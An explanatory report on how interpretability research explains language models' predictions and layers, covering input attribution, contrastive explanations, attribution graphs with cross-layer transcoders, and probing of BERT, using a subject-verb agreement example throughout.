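# Local and global understanding of how language models represent language across their layers

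## What local and global explanations are, and what a layer holds

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a well-trained model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A local explanation is an account of why a model produced one particular output for one particular input, such as why it favoured "are" after these five words. A global explanation is an account of how a model represents or computes something across all inputs of a kind, such as how it represents grammatical number in all sentences where a verb has to match its subject.

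A local explanation doesn't provide a global one, or the reverse. A researcher may establish that the model predicted "are" in the example above because of the word "keys", and still not know how the model treats number in questions or in sentences with two subjects. Another may find that the plural is easy to detect in the model's internal vectors for thousands of nouns, and not know whether the model used those vectors to predict "are". Much of the research has asked where grammar and meaning appear between input and output, so it helps to know first what lies between them.

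### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design part by part. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (the running example treats each word as one token). It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, which are successive processing steps numbered from the input upwards. The base version of BERT, the Google model on which much of the early work is based, has twelve layers. Each layer produces one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language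 Models* (2022) points out that this makes it straightforward to examine the layers one by one for the same linguistic information.

Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between positions: it adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of material from other tokens' vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) then transforms each position on its own, with no access to the neighbours. Both add their results to the vector that was already there instead of replacing it. In a slightly shortened form of the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, the hidden states after layer $\ell$ are

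$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the embeddings, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ for whatever the two parts of layer $k$ added. This running sum is the residual stream.

In a GPT-type model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the sixth word from the hidden state of the fifth, "cabinet". The embedding of "cabinet" contains nothing about keys, and an MLP cannot read from other positions. So at some layer attention must have carried the plural to that position, either straight from "keys" or through a word in between. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the hidden state is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the score for "are"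 can be split into one share for the embedding, one for each MLP, and one for each attention head, which is what Ferrando and colleagues call the parallel units inside a layer's attention. BERT uses the text on both sides and fills in blanks, but it stacks its layers in the same way.

The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues argue that they can omit it because, for a fixed input, the step is close to multiplying by a single number once the neighbouring weights absorb the rest. That number changes from one input to the next, so the sum applies to only one input at a time.

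Because the hidden state is a sum, a layer can hold information that an earlier layer computed. The hidden state after layer 8 contains what layers 1 to 8 have written, except anything that a later addition cancelled. If a researcher can read a word's grammatical number off layer 8, layer 2 may have computed it, or the embedding may have contained it from the start, as is likely for a form like "keys". Some newer designs complicate this picture. The hyper-connection models in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), with 15 and 30 billion parameters, keep four residual streams side by side. Each token therefore has four vectors instead of the usual one, and anyone comparing layers must decide how to combine them.

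### The linguistic levels

To find out what the vectors contain, researchers compare them with the labels linguists attach to text. The examples below come from the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty, so the guard oiled them."

| Level | What the label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the class of a word | "keys" is a noun, "oiled" a verb |
| Inflection | the grammatical form of a word | "keys" is plural, "oiled" is past tense |
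| Constituents | groups of words that act as a unit, one inside another | "the keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase, with "to the cabinet" inside it |
| Dependencies | a link from each word to the word it depends on | "guard" depends on "oiled" as its subject, "cabinet" depends on "keys" |
| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | the guard does the oiling, and "them" is what gets oiled |
| Coreference | expressions that refer to the same thing | "them" and "the keys to the cabinet" |

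Constituents and dependencies are two ways of drawing the same sentence as a tree. *From Text to Graph* (Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a dependency tree as starting from the main verb and linking word to word, and a constituency tree as starting from the largest phrases and dividing them. Semantic roles are distinct from both because they can stay the same when the grammar changes. The door is the object in "The guard opened the door" and the subject in "The door opened", but in both sentences it is the thing that opens.

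Agreement between subject and verb needs more than one level. "Is" and "are" differ in inflection, but the sentence's dependencies determine which noun the verb agrees with. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the cabinet sentence wrong.

### How surveys define local and global

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts explanation methods into local and global. Local explanation concerns how a model makes a prediction for a specific input, and it includes four families of methods: scores for the importance of input words, analyses of attention, comparisons with other examples, and explanations in natural language. Global explanation concerns how the model works overall, and in particular what its neurons, hidden layers and larger modules have encoded. Its methods are probes (small classifiers that predict a linguistic label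 from hidden states), studies of single neurons, and searches for human concepts in the model's vectors. Although a neuron is a tiny part of a model, studying one is global in this sense because a claim such as "this neuron responds to plurals" is about every input.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, put the local half into a formula. Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the prompt. A local explanation is a simpler function $g$ that behaves like $f$ in a neighbourhood $N_x$ of inputs around $x$. The best $g$ is the one that minimises

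$$L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$ within the neighbourhood, $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets the price of complication. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) treats both halves in this way. There a local explanation has to be accurate and simple within a set distance of one input, and a global explanation has to be so across the whole region of inputs that matter for the task.

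On this view, local and global explanations differ only in the size of the region they cover, so widening the region would turn one into the other. This is harder with text, because similar wording is a poor guide to which sentences belong together. "The key to the cabinet" differs from the running example by one letter but calls for "is", while "The keys that the guard had left in the cabinet" differs by many words and still calls for "are". The definition also covers only inputs and outputs, so a set of rules that perfectly imitated the model's choice of verb would count as a global explanation even if it contained nothing about layers. Research on layers needs a stricter definition, under which an explanation must describe how the model represents or computes what is being explained.

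An explanation can hold locally and fail globally. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans. Income may be enough to explain the decision for one applicant, because other people with the same income would probably get the same answer whatever their age. Income may still have little relevance across all applicants if the outcomes depend on how several features combine. The explanation "the word 'keys' produces a plural verb" has the same limit. It is correct for "The keys to the cabinet", but it doesn't hold for English in general, because the verb after "The guard with the keys" is singular.

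Atakishiyev and colleagues think that global explanation is generally harder than local explanation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that research on text favours local explanations because a single prediction is easier to inspect and validate. But which task is harder depends on the kind of explanation. For explanations of the loan kind, *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* reports that, under certain assumptions about the data, a simple greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best global explanation, while the local version of the problem allows no such approximation.

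### Rival uses of the two words

Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace a model's internal computation, and surveys disagree about how to classify it. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "mechanistic" as another name for global. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels: local explanations of predictions, global analyses of what linguistic knowledge a model encodes and how it changes across layers, and mechanistic work on the structures that give rise to outputs. Neither classification fits what Barez and colleagues report about circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. They describe mechanistic work of both kinds. Global work looks for a circuit that reproduces a capability on a whole dataset of queries, while local work traces how internal features led to the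 output on a single query.

Other authors use "local" and "global" to describe how much of the model is being studied. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), make "locality" one dimension of their taxonomy, and note that a simple probe for one feature may be local while a more elaborate probe can uncover global patterns. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, adopt this dimension for their review of 337 articles, with the residual stream at the global end and individual neurons at the local end. The neuron studies that Zhao and colleagues classify as global would be local by this measure.

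The two scales are easy to mix up. A table in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) classifies edge probing, which tests BERT for several linguistic levels, as both local and global. The table classifies ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, as local, although Barez and colleagues list it among methods that evaluate a circuit by its performance on a dataset.

Other papers use the terms in stranger ways. Yáñez-Romero and colleagues call methods local if they analyse a model's internal structure and global if they sample the model in various ways, which is close to the reverse of what most surveys mean. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) uses "global" to describe the language, not the explanation. It counts semantic roles and syntactic dependencies as global phenomena because they can span long stretches of text. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural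 Language Models?* (2022), Kunz and Kuhlmann define a layer's local score as its gain over the layer just below it, and its global score as its gain over the embeddings. Both scores are averages over a dataset, so both are global in the sense of Zhao and colleagues.

From here on, "local" means about one input, and "global" means about all inputs of a kind. When a study uses either word differently, this report gives the study's definition.

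### Layer profiles

Most global statements about layers are based on a layer profile, a curve that shows how a measurement, usually probe accuracy, changes from layer to layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann, for instance, drew their training data from 1,000 sentences that linguists had labelled, trained a separate probe on the hidden states of each BERT layer, and averaged the accuracy over ten training runs. They describe the classical curve for the higher linguistic levels as rising steeply at first, then flattening, and often dropping in the last layers.

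Each point on the curve is the proportion of words in the test set that the probe labels correctly. This makes the profile a global statement, but it also hides what happens in individual sentences. Suppose that a probe labels 80 of 100 words correctly at layer 4 and 90 at layer 8. Perhaps ten words became readable between those layers and nothing else changed, or perhaps twenty became readable and ten others stopped being readable. The curve is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show at which layer the label for any particular word first became available.

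Some studies compress the profile further into a single number, the "expected layer", which is the average of the layer numbers weighted by the improvement each layer brings. If half of the improvement came at layer 2 and half at layer 10, the expected layer would be 6, even though layer 6 brought no improvement. *Derivational Probing* (2025) notes that the measure was originally meant to describe the broad order in which linguistic abilities appear, rather than to pinpoint the layers that build a specific structure.

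A peak in a profile also shows only that some layers score higher than others. Graichen and colleagues found that studies most often report the strongest probing results for syntax in the middle layers, and that they typically describe the encoding there as stronger, not exclusive. Some profiles have almost no peak. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports that information about inflection is about equally accessible at every layer in all the models it covers.

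In the running example, a flat profile like this means that a researcher could probably recover "plural" from the hidden state of "keys" at any layer. But the model made its prediction at "cabinet". The curve measures only how well each word's vector reveals that word's own form, so it doesn't show at which layer the plural of "keys" reached the position of "cabinet", or whether the plural raised the score of "are".

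## Explaining one prediction: input attribution and traced computation

The most common local explanation of a language model's output gives each input word a score, called an attribution. A high score for "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" would mean that this word did a lot to make the model predict "are". Attributions are fairly easy to compute and read, but different methods can give different scores for the same sentence, and the scores contain no information about layers. A more recent kind of local explanation traces the computation from layer to layer, which takes far more effort.

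### Scores for input words

The most direct way to score an input word's effect on a prediction is to remove the word. Yin and Neubig (2022) describe this method, called erasure, in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. The model runs once on the full input and again with the word's embedding set to zero. The word's score is the output token's score in the first run minus its score in the second. The drawback is that every word needs its own run of the model.

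Gradient methods estimate the same thing more cheaply. The gradient of a score with respect to an embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ and $q(y \mid x)$ the model's score for the output token $y$ given the input $x$. The attribution known as gradient times input is

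$$S(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y \mid x) \cdot x_i$$

The dot means multiplying each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the products. The result estimates how much the score would drop if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant as it shrank.

For a small example with invented numbers, suppose that embeddings have only two entries, that "keys" is (2, 1) and "cabinet" is (1, 3). Suppose also that the slopes of the score for "are" are (0.4, 0.1) at "keys" and (0.5, 0.5) at "cabinet". Then

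$$S(\text{keys}) = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$$

$$S(\text{cabinet}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.0$$

By these scores, "cabinet" contributed more than twice as much to the prediction of "are" as "keys" did. This may be accurate even though "cabinet" is singular. The last word before the gap strongly influences what kind of word can come next, and a noun like "cabinet" makes any verb more likely than, say, another noun. The score combines that general support for a verb with the word's effect on whether the verb is singular or plural.

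### Why this word and not another

Yin and Neubig found this pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the predicted one, here "from". That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit after "from" just as well.

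Their solution is to explain a difference between two scores. They choose a target $y_t$, the word that the model predicted, and a foil $y_f$, a word that it could have predicted instead. The contrastive version of gradient times input is

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\left(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\right) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so $S^*$ is the word's score for the target minus its score for the foil. In the invented example, the slopes of the score for "is" are (−0.3, 0.1) at "keys" and (0.6, 0.6) at "cabinet".

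| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| cabinet | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

"Cabinet" strongly supports both verbs, and most of that support cancels, leaving a slight push towards the singular. "Keys" now stands out as the reason for the plural.

When GPT-2 predicts "barking" in the sentence about the dog, contrasting that word with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop". A prediction therefore has one contrastive explanation for each foil, or alternative word, so anyone asking why the model predicted "barking" has to specify the alternative.

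To check these explanations against grammar, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of minimally different pairs of English sentences in which only one sentence is acceptable. For example, one pair contrasts "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with the same sentence ending in "herself". They used a rule to find the word that determines which ending is acceptable, here "teenagers", and tested whether the attribution ranked it highly. Across twelve sentence types, with GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally found this word better than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between this word and the one being predicted.

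This is good evidence that contrast helps, but it assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would. If GPT-2 got the pronoun's number from some other cue, a correct explanation would fail the test. The BLiMP test therefore measures whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people would point to. Shilpika and colleagues describe how researchers distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what supported the prediction.

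Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict what the model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two easily confused words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had rated more likely. Each student worked through ten pairs of words with 40 sentences per pair, for 4,000 answers in all. For each pair, students were randomly assigned to see either no explanation or one of four kinds. GPT-2 had chosen the correct word in exactly half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by picking the correct word themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

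| Explanation shown | All cases | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 |
| Gradient times input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 |

The best explanation raised participants' accuracy by about four percentage points over no explanation, and contrast accounted for less than half of that gain. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, participants did little better than chance with any of the explanations or none. They also rated the explanations more favorably than the results justify. They called contrastive erasure useful in 65% of cases and ordinary erasure in 47%, but the difference in accuracy was 1.5 points. Because participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they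 were guessing, the test can't show whether they learned anything about GPT-2 that would help them with a new sentence.

### From scores to grammatical structure

Yin and Neubig also combined their explanations into a more global account. They took 500 Wikipedia sentences for each of a set of common target words and explained why the model chose the target over each of 10,000 foils. They then grouped the foils whose explanations were similar across the 500 sentences. If the model uses the same context words to choose "he" over "she" and over "herself", those two foils should fall into the same group.

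Many groups matched grammatical categories. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of feminine pronouns. With "page", another consisted largely of plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The embeddings alone wouldn't have produced this plural group, because the nearest neighbours of "tabs" include both singular and plural nouns. Other groups are harder to interpret, such as those for "back" and "five", where the published examples are mostly very common words like "the", "to" and "and". The explanations also gave some idea of how GPT-2 makes particular choices. It often used names such as "Veronica" to choose a pronoun's gender, and when it got the gender wrong, the input often contained a gender-neutral name or words of the opposite gender.

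But grammar consists largely of relations between words, and a list with one score per word has no place for a relation. What "keys" contributes depends on the other words, as "The guard with the keys" illustrates. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, point out that ordinary attributions lump together what a word does by itself and what it does in combination with others. They compared several methods that score pairs of words instead. The simplest, group ablation, removes both words at once:

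$$\Gamma_{i,j} = v(x) - v(x_{\setminus ij})$$

where $v(x)$ is the model's output on the full input and $v(x_{\setminus ij})$ its output without words $i$ and $j$. This score still includes whatever each word does separately. Other methods try to isolate the joint effect, for instance by using second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one word changes when the other word changes.

To find out which method to trust, Jumelet and Zuidema trained very small networks on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of nested brackets of two types, so that "([])" is well formed and "([))" is not. The networks learned to tell well-formed strings from ill-formed ones without error. To do this, a network must match each opening bracket with its partner, so a faithful method should give partners the highest interaction score. Jumelet and Zuidema measured this with an average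 rank that is 1 if the partner always comes first and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

The results depended heavily on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the words that the method removes. On the bracket language, group ablation scored 0.684 when zeros replaced the removed brackets and 1.000 when brackets of the other type did. In a simpler language, where the only rule is that the first two symbols must be the same, group ablation scored 1.00 with replacements from well-formed strings and 0.53 with replacements from ill-formed ones. Another method, Archipelago, scored 0.24 with replacements from well-formed strings and 1.00 with replacements from ill-formed ones.

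Jumelet and Zuidema then turned to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which they trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They counted a method as successful if each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in the sentence's dependency tree. Group ablation reached 0.757, the best result, when a padding token (a meaningless filler) replaced the missing words. It fell to 0.491, which is chance, when the replacements came from real text.

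Feature interactions recover some syntax, but only loosely. A score of 0.757 means that, on average, the correct word outranked about three quarters of the others, not that it came first. The test covered only sentences of up to 14 tokens, and scores were lower for the longer ones. A syntax tree drawn from these interactions for a single sentence would have many wrong links.

Researchers also could not have used the artificial languages to choose a baseline for RoBERTa. Replacing words with zeros worked poorly on the brackets but was among the best options for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem: a method that is faithful where the right answer is known may not be faithful in a large language model. They also leave open the possibility that the methods worked and RoBERTa uses dependencies less than they expected.

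### When methods disagree about one sentence

Disagreement of this kind is normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that are widely treated as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. At values below 0.5, two methods may easily rank different words as the most important for the same prediction.

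Often, though, the methods give different scores because they measure different things. Take the input "Both keys", where each word marks the plural. Suppose either word alone would raise the score for "are" by 1, and the two together raise it no further. Erasure gives each word a score of zero, since removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a word's contribution over every combination of the other words, gives each of them 0.5. Both results are correct, because the output doesn't depend on "keys" as long as "Both" is present, and "keys" also accounts for half of the total effect.

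For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats a disagreement between methods as informative only if they explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. If a single method ranks the words differently each time it runs with the same settings, the method itself is unstable. A better method won't remove the problem altogether. The paper cites a proof that no attribution method can have three desirable properties at once: linearity (the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions), completeness (the scores add up to the total effect) and a form of faithfulness.

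Some methods also have biases that don't come from the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on BERT-type classifiers, partly with artificial sequences of commas and full stops. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased. In the older BERT model, a bias towards certain positions appeared mostly near the end of the input. This could distort research on agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet", the last word is the misleading noun, so a method that favours the end of the input would make it look as if the model had attended to "cabinet" even if it hadn't.

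Shilpika and colleagues proposed an attribution method that doesn't require choosing a baseline. They average over all the words that could stand in a word's place, instead of replacing it with zeros, and weight each alternative by the probability the model gives it based on the rest of the prompt. For "keys", that would mean comparing the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its average after "The key to the cabinet", "The door to the cabinet" and so on. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. They compared the method with five established ones on six language models, using four measures of faithfulness, and it was usually better than the others or close to them. However, they used only seven prompts, and the calculation is slow because it runs through the model's entire vocabulary for every word. They make a fair point that the established methods all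 depend on settings the user has to choose.

The statement "the model predicted 'are' because of 'keys'" is incomplete until it specifies the foil and the baseline. It is better supported if several methods agree when they use the same foil and baseline. Averaging over many sentences can cancel random errors in the scores, which is one reason aggregate results, such as those for groups of foils, can look cleaner than individual ones. Averaging doesn't remove systematic bias, and the scores for a single sentence can contain both kinds of error.

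### Building an attribution graph

Even if every method agreed on "keys", we still wouldn't know at which layer the plural information reached the position of "cabinet", or what the model did with it there. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing these intermediate steps. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

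They begin by replacing the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. An MLP consists of neurons, and a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. So Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$:

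$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

Here $a^\ell$ lists how active each feature is, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features at a layer can write to that layer and to all later ones, so the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

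Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output and penalizes having many features active. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Researchers label the features by hand, mainly from the texts that activate them and the output words they promote.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token on half of these prompts can't explain the original without some correction.

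The repair applies to one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each attention head takes from each position) and the scaling numbers in layer normalisation at their values on this prompt. The result is called the local replacement model. The corrections guarantee that its output on this prompt is identical to the original model's. This would be true even if the features were meaningless, so the match is not evidence in favour of the replacement model.

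The point of the freezing is to make everything between the features linear. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes from $s$ to a later feature $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, then the edge between them and the total input to $t$ are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In the running example, again with invented features and numbers, a "plural noun" feature at "keys" might have an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "plural subject" feature at "cabinet", so it would contribute 2. If a singular feature at "cabinet" contributed −1 and an error correction contributed 0.5, the total would be 1.5, and the "plural subject" feature would be active if its threshold was below 1.5. The complete graph contains the input embeddings, all active features, the error corrections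 and the candidate output tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph has to shrink before anyone can read it. A pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $\tilde{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

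where $I$ is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. Researchers then merge related features by hand into groups and draw the simplified diagrams that appear in publications. No automatic method of grouping was good enough for this, so the final picture depends partly on their judgement.

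### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing or amplifying a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model.

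The test behind that respectable figure is easier than it looks, because the experiments also keep the attention patterns frozen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a direct link between two features is then almost certain to pass. A more meaningful test is whether the effects continue from the second feature to a third and on to the output, and there the agreement is weaker. The replacement model and the original respond similarly one layer after a disturbance, but discrepancies build up over the following layers. The researchers also often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, rather than zero, to change the output noticeably. The checks therefore support the broad routes in a graph better than the exact strength of each edge.

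Freezing the attention patterns leaves a more serious gap, because the attribution graph then can't show why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the reason the model attended to that word, which is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. A graph for "The keys to the cabinet" would have the same limitation. It could show that information about the plural moved from "keys" to "cabinet", but not how the model picked out "keys" as the source, which is the interesting part of subject-verb agreement.

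A graph can also be misleading about which layers do a computation. Since a cross-layer feature can write to many layers, it can absorb a series of similar steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is "Denmark". The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The cross-layer graph is far easier to read, but it misrepresents where the computation happens if the original model really does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers.

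### Opposites in three languages

In the best-known linguistic case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic, which makes the model, asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or whether the languages share a common core. The researchers had the model complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and built an attribution graph for each version.

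The three graphs have similar structures. At the word for "small", features in early layers represent the word's meaning as a size. At the final position, features in the middle layers represent the idea of an antonym, and together these lead to features that promote "large". Other features track the language of the text from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and steer the output to the right word in that language. The features for size, antonyms and largeness respond to text in many languages.

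If this account is right, researchers should be able to change each ingredient separately. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the size features with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. When they replaced the language features in the first few layers, it still gave the opposite of "small", but in a different language.

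These experiments are the strongest evidence because they changed the output of the real model, not just of its replacement. Features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese, which is hard to explain unless the languages share part of the computation. However, the swap from antonyms to synonyms only worked when the new features were about four times as strong as on their original prompt. That may push the model into a state that never occurs normally.

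The graphs also leave out the central step, which is how "small" turns into "large". Lindsey and colleagues can show that the antonym features matter and that features for largeness follow. But the antonym features affect the word "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method doesn't trace that. The researchers present this as a concrete example of the method's weakness.

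Even across these three prompts, the explanations overlap less than the diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Labels such as "say large" can also make features sound more general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but found none.

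The case study shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku used shared features for the meaning and separate ones for the language on these prompts, but not that it handles all antonyms this way, let alone grammar. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they probably over-represent computations that are easy to trace. The transcoder's features also have connections that are the same on every prompt, but these have mostly proved hard to interpret. Other researchers have tried to decompose a model's parameters instead.

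To find out whether the sharing is more widespread, Lindsey and colleagues used a global measurement. They took paragraphs on many topics, had them translated, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either, and compared the result with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the input and output were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. This fits the example of opposites, which had language features in the first layers and antonym features in the middle. But the measurement averages over paragraphs and counts active features whether or not they affect the output, so it can't confirm the mechanism on any given sentence.

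Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), who were not part of that team, have since found a similar pattern in models they trained on different mixtures of languages. Using cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, they found that the models used very similar features across languages and relied on language-specific ones in the later layers. Models trained without English developed the same kind of shared space, which is evidence against the idea that the shared features are basically English ones. An earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues could suggest that idea. English has a privileged position in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the shared features for largeness often push more strongly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in other languages.

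## Probing every layer: the 2019 finding of a processing order in BERT

Unlike an attribution graph, which starts from one prompt, probing starts from thousands of sentences that linguists have already labelled. Researchers then test at which layers a simple classifier can recover the labels. In 2019 several groups did this with BERT and found that its layers seemed to follow the order of a traditional language-processing program, with grammar first and meaning later. The order held on average, but one of the papers that reported it also included sentences in which it fails.

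BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results that Graichen and colleagues reviewed. They counted 27 probing studies of BERT-type models in 2022 but only 11 in 2023, after an influential criticism of the method. They contrast the strict pipeline of 2019 with a later view in which the stages overlap. Researchers still use the 2019 measurements, though, so it is important to know exactly what those measurements capture.

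### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 4 of BERT encodes grammatical number. She runs BERT on a set of labelled sentences and saves the layer-4 hidden state of every noun. Then she trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict "singular" or "plural" from each saved vector. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ but keeps BERT's own weights frozen. Otherwise, training could change the hidden states to suit the task, and the probe would no longer measure what BERT had learned beforehand. The probe's accuracy on new sentences is the result for layer 4. Training a new probe on each of the other layers gives the rest of the layer profile.

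A successful probe supports a global statement because the same $w$ and $b$ have to work for every noun in every sentence. But high accuracy isn't enough by itself, since a probe can classify "keys" as plural from the word alone. Researchers therefore compare each layer with a baseline, such as the embeddings (layer 0) or a network with random weights. Even a clear gain over the baseline is limited evidence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by the Stanford researcher John Hewitt, points out that a probe can only establish whether a model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

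### A syntax tree in the distances between words

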